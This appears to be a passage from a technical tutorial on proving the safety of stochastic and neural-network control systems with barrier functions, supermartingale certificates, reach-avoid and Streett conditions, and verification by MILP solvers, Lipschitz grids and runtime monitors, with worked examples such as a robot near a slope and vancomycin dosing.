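P(V reaches λ within N steps) ≤ (V(start) + cN)/λ.

For the disturbed system, c is 0.0001, so the bound is 20% for 1,000 steps and gives no information from step 9,000 onwards.

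If the dock is leaky, the certificate for the robot near the slope changes in the same way. The guess of 0 at Dock now rises by one in a million per step, and no other value rises. The risk from Home over 1,000 steps is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.001 = 10.1%. The true risk is about 9.2%.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) derives this bound from the exact calculation of finite-horizon risk. That calculation starts with values of 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then works backwards in time. A barrier function overestimates those starting values, and c overestimates how much the risk grows with each further step. The bound can be loose because c must be large enough for the state where the risk grows most.

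In one example, each step adds a normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation 0.1 to x. The safe region is the interval from −1 to 1, and x starts between −0.25 and 0.25. If V is 1 outside the safe region and 0 inside, c is about 0.5, because a state at the edge leaves with probability one half. The bound is then useless after two steps. Using a fourth-degree polynomial for V instead proves that the system stays safe for 10 steps with probability at least 82.75%. The true probability is about 99%.

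A better choice of V cannot always close this gap. Suppose the robot starts at the leaky Dock, with V equal to v there and 1 at Crash. The expected rise in V per step is (1 − v) divided by a million, so the bound over a million steps is v + (1 − v) = 1 for any v, while the true risk is about 63%. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that grid methods converge to the true finite-horizon risk as the cells shrink, and show that barrier functions of this kind have no such guarantee. Grid methods usually need far more computation.

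### Reaching a target without failing on the way

A robot that must not crash usually also has somewhere to go. A reach-avoid property requires the system to reach a target region without entering an unsafe state first. In 2023, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, introduced a supermartingale for this. To prove a success probability of at least p < 1, a continuous function V must meet four conditions:

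1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, the expected value of V falls by at least ε from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

By Ville's inequality, the probability that V reaches 1/(1 − p) before the run enters the target is at most 1 − p. Under condition 4, V falls by ε on average at each step until the run enters the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Since V is nonnegative, this cannot continue forever, so one of these two events happens with probability one.

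The following values certify that, with probability at least 0.9, the learned policy takes the robot from Home to Dock without a crash. For p = 0.9, the level 1/(1 − p) is 10.

| State | V | Expected V at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0.97 |
| Edge | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| Slope | 10.1 | no condition, because V is above 10 |
| Crash | 10.1 | no condition, because V is above 10 |
| Dock | 0 | no condition, because Dock is the target |

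The same table is valid for the leaky dock, where the robot later crashes with probability one. A reach-avoid certificate puts no condition on V inside the target, so its guarantee ends when the system reaches the target. To extend the guarantee to unlimited time, an engineer also has to show that the system can stay safe in the target, for example by proving that the target is an invariant set.

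Žikelić and colleagues trained the policy and V together as two neural networks. After each round of training, a verifier checked the conditions and added any violations to the training data. The method gave the first formal reach-avoid guarantees over unlimited time for a broad class of continuous random systems. For comparison, they also trained a certificate only for reaching the target and derived a safety bound from it. The table shows the highest success probability that each method proved.

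| Task | Reaching only, safety afterwards | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | no proof | 90.4% |

They also started with poorly trained policies, which had 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning instead of 100. When they kept such a policy fixed and trained only V, they found no certificate for any of the three tasks within the three-hour time limit. When they trained the policy too, they proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

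### Properties that concern the whole run

Some tasks never end, such as a warehouse robot's task of answering every delivery request. A Streett condition expresses such a task with a set of trigger states and a set of goal states. A run satisfies the condition if it visits the triggers only finitely often or the goals infinitely often. Combinations of Streett conditions cover all ω-regular properties, including everything expressible in linear temporal logic, which designers often use to specify shields. To express a property this way, the system may first need a monitor that tracks the relevant history.

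A Streett supermartingale W proves that a policy satisfies such a condition with probability one. It comes with an absorbing set I that contains the start, called a supporting invariant. Within I, W is never negative and must behave as follows:

- at a trigger state that is not a goal, its expected value falls by at least a fixed ε > 0,
- at a state that is neither a trigger nor a goal, its expected value does not rise,
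- at a goal state, it may do anything.

From a state with value W, the expected number of trigger visits before the next goal is at most W/ε. A run that stops visiting goals therefore makes only finitely many more trigger visits.

For pure safety, the supporting invariant I is a sufficient proof by itself. Suppose Crash is the only trigger and there are no goals. Crash leads only to itself, so W can never decrease there, and the conditions can hold only if I excludes Crash. An absorbing set that contains the start and excludes Crash already proves that the robot crashes with probability zero, so W could be 0 everywhere.

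A proof that a policy satisfies a property with probability at least p combines the two kinds of certificate. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) splits the property into a safety part and a part about what eventually happens. Ville's inequality can bound the probability of ever leaving a chosen region, and a Streett supermartingale can prove the second part for runs that stay inside it. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) matches inequalities like Ville's to safety, convergence theorems to reaching a target, and the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which Zhang used for Q-learning, to Streett conditions.

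### Value functions as certificates

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that reinforcement learning already computes something close to a Streett supermartingale. They choose a reward that makes the policy's value function V rise on average as the system approaches a goal. The function W = C − V, where C is the largest possible value of V, then falls on average.

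Suppose the parking robot has to visit Dock infinitely often. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there, and γ is 0.99.

| State | Value V | W = 100 − V | Expected W at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 98.505 | 1.495 | 0.5 |
| Edge | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Dock | 100 | 0 | 0 |

W falls by at least 0.995 outside Dock, so it is a valid certificate on the invariant set {Home, Edge, Dock}. Under the learned policy, any supporting invariant that contains Home also contains Crash. Crash has value 0, so W stays at 100 there and the check correctly fails.

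For general Streett conditions, this design also rewards states from which the system will never visit a trigger or a goal again. Finding those states requires knowing the policy's absorbing sets, which is usually unrealistic. An alternative design needs only the specification. It rewards goals, penalises triggers and discounts only at those two kinds of state. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty, and how large depends on a bound on the expected number of trigger visits before the next goal.

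The theorems cover finite, countably infinite and continuous state spaces, but the experiments used a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, the researchers tested one policy that satisfied it with probability one and one that did not. The certificates passed for all eight satisfying policies and failed for the other eight, whose success probabilities ranged from 2% to 83% according to the model checker PRISM.

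Abate and colleagues calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations, rather than learning them from samples, and found the supporting invariants by listing all reachable states. If a learned W passes the check, the proof is valid however inaccurate the learning was. But the guaranteed decrease in W can be very small. With the first reward design and γ = 0.99, if reaching a rewarded state can take 1,000 steps on average, the paper's general lower bound on the decrease is only about 0.0000004 per step, while the values of W range up to 100. A small error in a neural network could hide such a decrease. Abate and colleagues leave neural networks and continuous experiments to future work.

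### When a certificate exists

Every safe system has a certificate if V can be any function. In a system without probabilities, V can be 0 at every reachable state and 1 elsewhere. In a random system under a fixed policy, V can be the exact risk, which passes the one-step check with equality. If the safe region is bounded and the system has a Gaussian disturbance of fixed size, the true risk over unlimited time is 1, so no supermartingale can give a useful bound.

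Engineers usually search for a V of a particular form, such as a continuous function, a polynomial or a neural network, and a safe system may have no certificate of that form. Suppose each step multiplies x by 1.4, without randomness, and |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. A system that starts at 0 stays there forever, and one that starts anywhere else eventually becomes unsafe, so the exact risk is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else. A supermartingale with λ = 1 must therefore be at least 1 at every state other than 0. If it is continuous, it must also be at least 1 at 0, so it cannot prove that starting there is safe.

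Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, proves that for many reach-avoid problems, a continuous certificate exists after all. His conditions on V differ somewhat from those of Žikelić and colleagues. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- From every starting state, the true success probability is strictly above the required one.
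- The disturbance spreads the next state out, so that very small regions have very small probability. A disturbance with a bounded density, added to the state, achieves this.

The system must also have continuous dynamics and stay within a bounded region for at least one step after leaving the safe set. Earlier results had weaker conclusions. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) covered reach-avoid problems with a single starting state, and a later extension to sets of starting states allowed certificates with jumps. Xue smooths such a certificate. The second assumption ensures that the few places where the smoothed function differs greatly from the original hardly affect its average after one step.

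Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, so a polynomial certificate exists too. If the system's dynamics are polynomial and the sets meet some further conditions, a standard optimisation method finds one as long as the engineer keeps raising the degree. The theorem does not give a sufficient degree in advance.

Oumer and colleagues give an example in which the degree matters greatly. Each step halves x and adds a normal disturbance with standard deviation 0.05. The system starts between 2 and 2.3, and states between 1.6 and 1.9 are unsafe. The first step almost always jumps over the unsafe interval, to about 1 or slightly more. Landing in it would take a disturbance of at least nine standard deviations, so the true risk is about 10⁻¹⁹.

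| Degree of polynomial | Proven probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 10.8% |
| 10 | 38.9% |

A low-degree polynomial cannot easily drop from at least 1 at 1.9 to nearly 0 at 2, so Oumer and colleagues replace the single polynomial with a sequence of simpler functions. Each function limits the expected value of the next function one step later. One function in the sequence still has to be a supermartingale, unless the method also uses k-induction.

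The example also depends on the rule that the process stops when x leaves the interval from 0 to 3. This soon happens, because x shrinks towards 0 and the noise pushes it below 0. Without this rule, the system would eventually enter the unsafe interval with probability one, and every positive bound in the table would be false.

Some safe systems still have a barrier function when the form of V is restricted. A system is monotone if a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later, as in a traffic network where extra cars never shorten the queues. Alavi and colleagues prove that if a monotone system is safe, and every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, then it has a barrier function that never decreases as the state grows, so a search can ignore all other functions.

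Under the original 2024 definition, a Streett supermartingale W can fail to exist even without a restriction on its form. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) gives a program without randomness in which an inner loop runs n times, n increases by one, and the outer loop repeats. The trigger is a step of the inner loop and the goal is a return to the outer loop, so the condition holds. The original definition limited how much W could rise at a goal. Over k rounds, the triggers require W to fall by a total that grows like k², while the total permitted rise grows only like k, so W would become negative. Kura and Unno removed the limit, which gives the version described above.

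Their version exists whenever the expected number of trigger visits before the next goal is finite from every state. They prove this with the induction rule, because that expected number is the least fixed point of a one-step operator. But the number of visits can be finite with probability one and still have an infinite expected value.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a coin flip. The coin is fair while she is solvent and biased against her while she is in debt, and she can borrow without limit. With probability one, she eventually falls into debt and stays there forever. However, the expected time until she first enters debt is infinite, so no nonnegative function W can fall in expectation by a fixed ε > 0 at every solvent step.

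Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the proof into parts. One part shows that the gambler enters debt with probability one, using a rule that does not require the average time to be finite. Another shows that her chance of ever becoming solvent again is below some fixed number less than 1, so she can do so only finitely many times.

This division provably works for every ω-regular property that holds with probability one. When the state space is countably infinite, suitable supermartingales exist for all the parts. If the property holds with a smaller probability, the method can prove a bound as close to that probability as desired. The proof takes I to be the set of states from which the chance of success is at least 1/k. On almost every successful run, this chance never gets arbitrarily close to zero. As k grows, the probability of staying in I forever therefore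 approaches the probability of success.

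## Neural networks, sampling and continuity

A certificate proves safety only after its one-step condition has been checked at every state. For the robot near the slope, this took five calculations. If the state is continuous and both the policy and the certificate are neural networks, there are infinitely many states to check.

Suppose a network V marks a state x as safe when V(x) ≤ 0, and let f(x) be the next state under the policy. If V marks no unsafe state as safe, the remaining task is to prove that V(f(x)) ≤ 0 whenever V(x) ≤ 0. A counterexample is a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f(x)) > 0.

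### Training, checking and adding counterexamples

Most methods look for V in a loop between a learner and a verifier, which Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) describe in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*:

1. The learner trains V, and often the policy too, with a penalty for violating the condition at sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a counterexample.
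3. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and returns to step 1.
4. If it proves that none exists, V is a valid certificate.

The final proof does not depend on the quality of the training, because the verifier checks the finished networks. But the loop may never finish, and a timeout does not show that the policy is unsafe.

### Exact solvers

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Once we know which neurons output 0, the whole network is a linear formula. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a method for solving linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, can therefore describe the network exactly. If z lies between −M and M, a neuron's output y satisfies

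y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − a), y ≤ M·a,

where a is 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver looks for a state that satisfies these constraints for every neuron and is also a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the condition holds at every state. However, 64 neurons have up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, so the solver has to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

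Because exact checks can be slow, the loop usually runs a faster search first. This search commonly follows the gradient from a few starting points and finds isolated counterexamples. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) instead uses randomised decision trees to find whole boxes of likely counterexamples, then trains the certificates on samples from these boxes. An exact solver still makes the final check. The certificates have two layers of 32 neurons. The table shows averages over three random starts. Coverage is the certified share of the states from which a simulation stayed safe for 100 steps.

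| Task | State variables | Gradient search | Box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% in 219 s | 97.4% in 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% in 5,793 s | 94.6% in 1,287 s |
| Small racing car | 4 | none within 150 minutes | 61.6% in 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% in 8,326 s | 45.0% in 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% in 7,955 s | 69.9% in 1,732 s |

The MILP solver needs piecewise linear dynamics, so Clement and colleagues replace the true dynamics with a ReLU network trained on samples. Their proof covers this network, and it carries over to the true system only if the network matches that system exactly at every certified state. A ReLU network can match linear dynamics exactly, but the pendulum's equations contain a sine, which no piecewise linear function can match on an interval. The pendulum certificate therefore applies only to the network.

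They also used the racing-car certificate in a shield and tested the shield in a detailed physics simulation with randomly placed obstacles. The ordinary controller crashed in all five runs, the backup controller in four, and the shielded car in none. The solver had proved that the backup controller never leaves the certified set, so its crashes show that the proof did not cover the conditions of those runs. For example, the verified model has a free corridor of constant width, while the simulation varied the width and delayed the steering by 0.11 seconds. The proof also does not cover the shield's braking when the predicted state lies outside the certified set. On a real track, the shielded car drove round six obstacles.

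### Grid points and a Lipschitz constant

The other kind of check tests finitely many points and uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function can change, to cover the states in between. Suppose V(f(x)) has Lipschitz constant 10 and is at most −0.01 at every tested point. At any state within 0.001 of a tested point, V(f(x)) is then at most −0.01 + 10 × 0.001 = 0, so the condition holds there too.

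Every state must therefore lie within 0.001 of a tested point. If a state variable ranges from 0 to 1, the points can be 0.002 apart, which takes 500 points. With several variables, the total is the product of the numbers needed for each, if distance is measured as the largest difference in any one variable.

| State variables | Points | Time at a million points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | under a millisecond |
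| 2 | 250,000 | a quarter of a second |
| 4 | 62.5 billion | 17 hours |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 500 years |

The checker can skip regions where V is clearly positive, because the condition applies only to states that V marks as safe.

The Lipschitz constant has to account for the policy, the dynamics and V together. Suppose V changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the state, the next state by at most 1 per unit of change in the current state or the action, and the policy's action by at most 4 per unit of change in the state. Then V(f(x)) changes by at most 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 per unit of change in the state. Multiplying the bounds for a network's layers gives a simple, valid bound for the network, but it is often far too high. In four dimensions, a bound that is ten times too high requires 10,000 times as many points.

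### Why the margin shrinks near an equilibrium

Some certificates require V to fall at every step. At an equilibrium, the next state equals the current one, so V cannot fall and the margin is zero.

Without disturbances, the line-following robot removes a fifth of its sideways distance x at each step, so V = |x| falls by 0.2|x|. The Lipschitz constants of V now and V at the next step are 1 and 0.8, so the Lipschitz constant of the fall is at most 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A tested point at distance r from the line therefore covers only the states within 0.2r/1.8 = r/9 of it. Covering the distances from 1 metre down to 1 millimetre takes 31 points on each side of the line. Covering those from 1 millimetre down to 1 micrometre takes another 31, and no finite number of points covers every distance down to 0.

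An invariant set avoids this problem because V does not have to decrease inside the set. From any distance up to 0.5, the next distance is at most 0.4, which leaves a margin of at least 0.1. A reach-avoid certificate also avoids the problem if the target region surrounds the equilibrium. A supermartingale for unlimited time cannot avoid it, because its condition can hold only with equality in a finite absorbing set such as Dock. An engineer therefore needs other evidence that such a set is absorbing.

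### Why a low average error is not enough

Training minimises the average error over sampled states, but a safety proof depends on the error at the worst state. If V is wrong by 1 on a millionth of the state space and exact elsewhere, its mean squared error is one millionth, even though every run might pass through the region where V is wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared several certificates on a simulated car with five state variables, for which they could calculate the largest safe set numerically. They used each certificate to filter the actions of a racing controller in 100 runs. One certificate, based on simulating a backup controller, rarely labelled unsafe states as safe (a false-safe rate of 2.35%), but the car crashed in 27 of its 100 runs. The researchers suspect that the smoothing needed to use this certificate in the filter caused the crashes. A certificate learned by reinforcement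 learning had a false-safe rate of 1.45%, and 99% of its runs were safe.

Sampling can bound the share of unsafe starting states. If N random starting states from the certified set all lead to safe runs, and (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, then at most a share ε of the set leads to failure, with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, about 2,300 runs are enough in any number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues used these values for a more detailed car model, with two-second runs. This guarantee allows up to one in a hundred certified states to be unsafe and does not cover what happens after two seconds.

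### Learned safety value functions

Another approach learns how close the system will come to failure. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative inside the unsafe region. The safety value S(x) is the smallest distance along the whole future run if the policy chooses the best actions. A state with S(x) ≥ 0 can stay safe forever, so high values are now good. In a system without randomness, S satisfies

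S(x) = min(l(x), the largest value of S at a possible next state).

The operator on the right-hand side is not a contraction, and the equation has other solutions. If a robot stands still at a dock one metre from danger, the equation at the dock is S = min(1, S), and any number up to 1 solves it. If a network starts with the value −5 there, fitting the network to the equation never corrects the error.

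An exact solution never overestimates safety. Along a run that takes the best actions, the solution's value never falls from one step to the next and never exceeds the distance l, so its value at the start is at most the smallest distance along the run. This is another coinductive argument, in which the true safety value is the greatest solution.

An approximate solution can rate an unsafe state as safe. Suppose a robot rolls towards a wall at one millimetre per step and cannot stop, and the approximate solution is S(x) = l(x), the robot's current distance from the wall. The right side of the equation is then one millimetre smaller than S(x), so S satisfies the equation to within a millimetre everywhere. When the robot is one metre from the wall, S(x) is one metre, which would mean that the robot never gets any closer, but it crashes after 1,000 steps.

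The usual remedy is a discounted equation:

S(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min(l(x), the largest value of S at a possible next state).

This operator is a contraction, so it has a unique solution, but that solution is too optimistic. The true safety value is at most l, so the discounted operator cannot lower it. By the ordered contraction rule, the discounted solution is then at least the true value. For the rolling robot, with distances beyond the wall counted as negative, the solution is the current distance minus 0.001γ/(1 − γ) metres. With γ = 0.99, every starting point more than 10 centimetres from the wall counts as safe. Raising γ to 0.9995, the value Wang and colleagues used for the reinforcement learning method, increases this threshold to about two metres, but no γ below 1 is correct for every distance.

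### Starting from states known to be safe

In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (2024), Castellano, Min and colleagues proposed learning from the undiscounted equation. They consider deterministic systems with finitely many actions, and label each state-action pair 0 if the system can stay safe forever afterwards and 1 if it cannot. One solution of the resulting equation labels every pair 1. They prove that every other solution describes a set of states that the system cannot enter from outside and in which it can stay safe forever.

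To avoid the solution that labels everything unsafe, their algorithm starts with examples known to be safe, such as states near an equilibrium. These examples always keep the label 0. The algorithm then collects transitions, labels them with the equation, and retrains the network until it agrees with its own labels on all the data.

They tested this on a pendulum that is controlled with five possible torques and fails if it falls past the horizontal. Over five random seeds, the method caused fewer failures during training than an established discounted method. After training, it was almost perfectly safe while still allowing a wide range of actions. The discounted method matched its safety only with cautious thresholds, which allowed a narrower range of actions.

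The theorem requires the equation to hold at every state, but the program checks it only on collected transitions, so the trained network is not a proven certificate. The known safe examples may also leave out part of the safe set. If there are two docks and all the examples come from the first, a solution may label the second dock and every state that can reach only that dock as unsafe.

Discounting is still common. The 2026 tutorial by Wang and colleagues relies on it for reinforcement learning, but warns that discounting can distort the value function. Another method in their comparison learns the safety value of a fixed backup controller instead of looking for the best actions. It labelled no unsafe states as safe in the five-variable car study, but had a false-unsafe rate of 37%.

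### From verified steps to unlimited time

In 2021, Bacci and colleagues gave the first proofs that neural policies stay safe over unlimited time. Their method enclosed the reachable states in polyhedra, using MILP to handle the policy network, until it had an enclosure that the system could not leave, called an invariant set. It used no learned certificate or value function. If the polyhedra overestimate the reachable states too much, they overlap the unsafe region and the method gives no proof.

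*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) presents a later method that trains the policy to be easier to verify, but proves safety only for the first K steps. It assumes that the dynamics are a known ReLU network. Training starts with a short horizon, gradually lengthens it, and repeatedly returns to states that failed or nearly failed. If one controller cannot handle all starting states, the method trains others for the rest.

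They tested the method on lane following, obstacle avoidance for a vehicle, and three drone tasks, one with moving obstacles. It verified horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. In one drone scenario, the goal is to verify the 50 steps the drone needs to pass a series of obstacles. The trained controllers also had no violations in full episodes, but the steps beyond K were only tested.

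A proof that the system stays safe for K steps extends to unlimited time if it also shows that the system is back in the set of starting states after K steps. The same proof then covers the next K steps, and so on by induction. The system may leave the starting set in between, as long as it stays safe. If several controllers have their own starting sets, each must bring the system into the starting set of some controller that can take over.

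The run can instead end in a set already known to be invariant, as with the filter that allowed an action only if the car could still stop. For a drone, this set could be a region where a simple controller can keep it hovering indefinitely.

Chaining fails if each block of K steps has a constant positive risk, for the same reason as at the leaky Dock.

### Drug doses

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) combine a network check with a machine-checked induction in *Vancomycert*. Their network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration is too high. The network receives the concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Their model gives the concentration t hours after a dose D as

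C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V_d(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V_d is the volume in which it spreads. The concentration peaks at time t\* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). If kₐ is 1 and kₑ is 0.1 per hour, for instance, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours and is 0.77 × D/V_d.

If the current concentration c is at most the safe limit, the network must output a new dose whose peak, added to c, is also at most the limit. For fixed patient constants, this condition is linear in c and the dose, so the solver Marabou can check it for all inputs in the permitted range.

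The proof assistant Rocq then checks the induction over doses. Each dose comes at least t\* after the previous one, so the concentration from earlier doses only falls from then on. The new dose adds at most the gap between the current concentration and the limit. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The formal total omits any drug in the blood before the first dose. The induction would still hold if this were added as a decaying term, as long as the controller measures it too.

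The margin disappears again at the boundary, because the only safe dose at the limit is zero. But the researchers had added a small positive amount to the network's output to meet the solver's requirements. They therefore require only that the dose be tiny when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and they treat tiny doses as zero, as a real pump would have to.

The network learned by imitating a rule-based controller on 50 simulated patients rather than by reinforcement, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well it treats infections. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The guarantee also depends on each patient's constants and on a model that treats the body as a single compartment.

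### Certificates in thousands of dimensions

Alavi and colleagues avoid the exponential growth of the grid for monotone systems, in which a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. Their certificate is a neural network V, built so that its output never decreases as the state grows.

The method divides the state space into boxes. In a box with lowest corner p and highest corner q, every state x satisfies V(f(x)) ≤ V(f(q)). It is therefore enough to check that V(f(q)) is at most the threshold whenever V(p) is. This takes one simulated step from q for a box of any size, and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

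| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2 | 9 | 5 seconds |
| Population model | 100 | 107 | 10 seconds |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

For comparison, a Lipschitz method used a million samples for the two-variable population model. With three variables, neither the Lipschitz method nor a counterexample-based method finished within 12 hours.

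The method needs a simulator that can start from any state, and a reason to believe that the system is monotone, since finitely many queries cannot prove this. It also requires every state above an unsafe one to be unsafe. This condition holds for limits on traffic density or drug concentration, but not for obstacles, because a robot far enough to the right of a pillar is safe. The number of queries grows linearly with the dimension only if the number of boxes does not grow with the dimension.

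This structure also makes safe control much easier. If there is a lowest input, it always leads to the lowest next state, so always choosing it is safe if any policy is safe. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds can be much looser.

### Checking certificates while the system runs

If checking the whole state space takes too long, a monitor can check only the part the system is about to enter. At each step, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor computes a set containing every state the system could reach within a fixed time and checks the certificate on that set. To warn in time, it has to finish before the next observation and look far enough ahead for a backup to take over.

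Checking only the points along a path can take far fewer points than checking the whole space. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, a margin of 0.01 and points 0.001 apart, a grid over six dimensions has 10¹⁸ points, while a path of length 1 through the same space needs only 1,000. In practice the monitor has to check a region around the path, because the exact future path is unknown.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. Checking one certificate with 8 layers of 16 neurons over the whole state space took more than two hours and ended without an answer. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 200 steps ahead. Out of 323 runs, it found violations of this certificate in 5 runs when looking 40 steps ahead and in 164 when looking 200 steps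 ahead.

A run without warnings shows only that the certificate was valid along that run and for a short time afterwards. To guarantee that the system stays safe forever, the designer also needs a backup that can always take over after a warning and keep the system safe from then on.

### What continuity rules out

The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, which can make some tasks impossible. Suppose a robot moves forward at constant speed towards a pillar that covers sideways positions from −0.3 to 0.3 metres. The robot starts at a sideways position x between −1 and 1 metres, and y(x) is its sideways position when it reaches the pillar. If the dynamics and the policy are continuous, so is y. If a robot starting at −1 passes on the left and one starting at 1 passes on the right, then by the intermediate value theorem some starting position leads to y = 0, where the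 robot hits the pillar.

More training cannot remove these crashes, but it can make them rarer. If y has Lipschitz constant 10, the starting position must change by at least 6 centimetres for y to go from −0.3 to 0.3, so at least 3% of the two-metre range leads to a crash. If the constant is a million, the dangerous interval could be less than a micrometre wide. Random tests would then almost never find it, and a Lipschitz check would need an extremely fine grid.

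A continuous policy can avoid the crash by always passing on the same side, if there is room, or by stopping in front of the pillar. Otherwise the designer needs a discontinuous choice, such as scoring each side and taking the higher score. In the racing-car experiment of Clement and colleagues, a separate planner picks the side, and the shield only checks the steering. A Lipschitz bound does not hold across such a switch, so the verifier has to treat the two choices separately. With noisy sensors, the robot may also need to store its first choice to avoid switching back and forth.

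The safety value can also jump, even if the dynamics are continuous. An example is the earlier system that multiplies x by 1.4 at each step and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1. With l(x) = 1 − |x|, the safety value over n steps is 1 − 1.4ⁿ|x|, which is continuous but gets steeper as n grows, with a slope of about 20 million after 50 steps. Over unlimited time, the value is 1 at x = 0 and negative everywhere else. Near such a jump, a continuous network must be wrong somewhere by at least half the jump, even if its average error is tiny. Wang and colleagues mention discounting as a way to restore continuity, but it brings back the optimistic error described above.

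### Rounding errors and learned models

A proof about exact arithmetic and a model can still cover a real system if the margin is large enough. Suppose an engineer has a grid check for a model of the dynamics. Let

- r be the largest distance from any state to a tested point,
- L be the Lipschitz constant of V at the model's next state,
- L_V be the Lipschitz constant of V itself,
- e be the largest distance between the model's next state and the real one,
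- ρ be the largest rounding error in the calculated values.

If V at the model's next state is at most −(L·r + L_V·e + ρ) at every tested point, then V is at most 0 at every real next state. With L = 10, r = 0.001, L_V = 2 and e = 0.005, the required margin is 0.02 + ρ. An exact solver removes the grid term L·r but not the other two. Clement and colleagues suggest such a margin for errors in their learned dynamics, but they do not use one in their experiments.

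Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a margin of 0.01. They matter where the condition holds only with equality, as at Dock, because MILP solvers commonly accept violations of about one millionth, which is as large as the leak there. One remedy is again to round every quantity in the direction that makes the check harder. Sirman and colleagues do this for the exponentials in their dosing formula, which are generally not fractions, by replacing each with a slightly larger or smaller fraction, whichever overestimates the concentration.

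The model error e is harder to bound, because bounding it from samples requires a Lipschitz constant for the true dynamics, which samples alone cannot provide.
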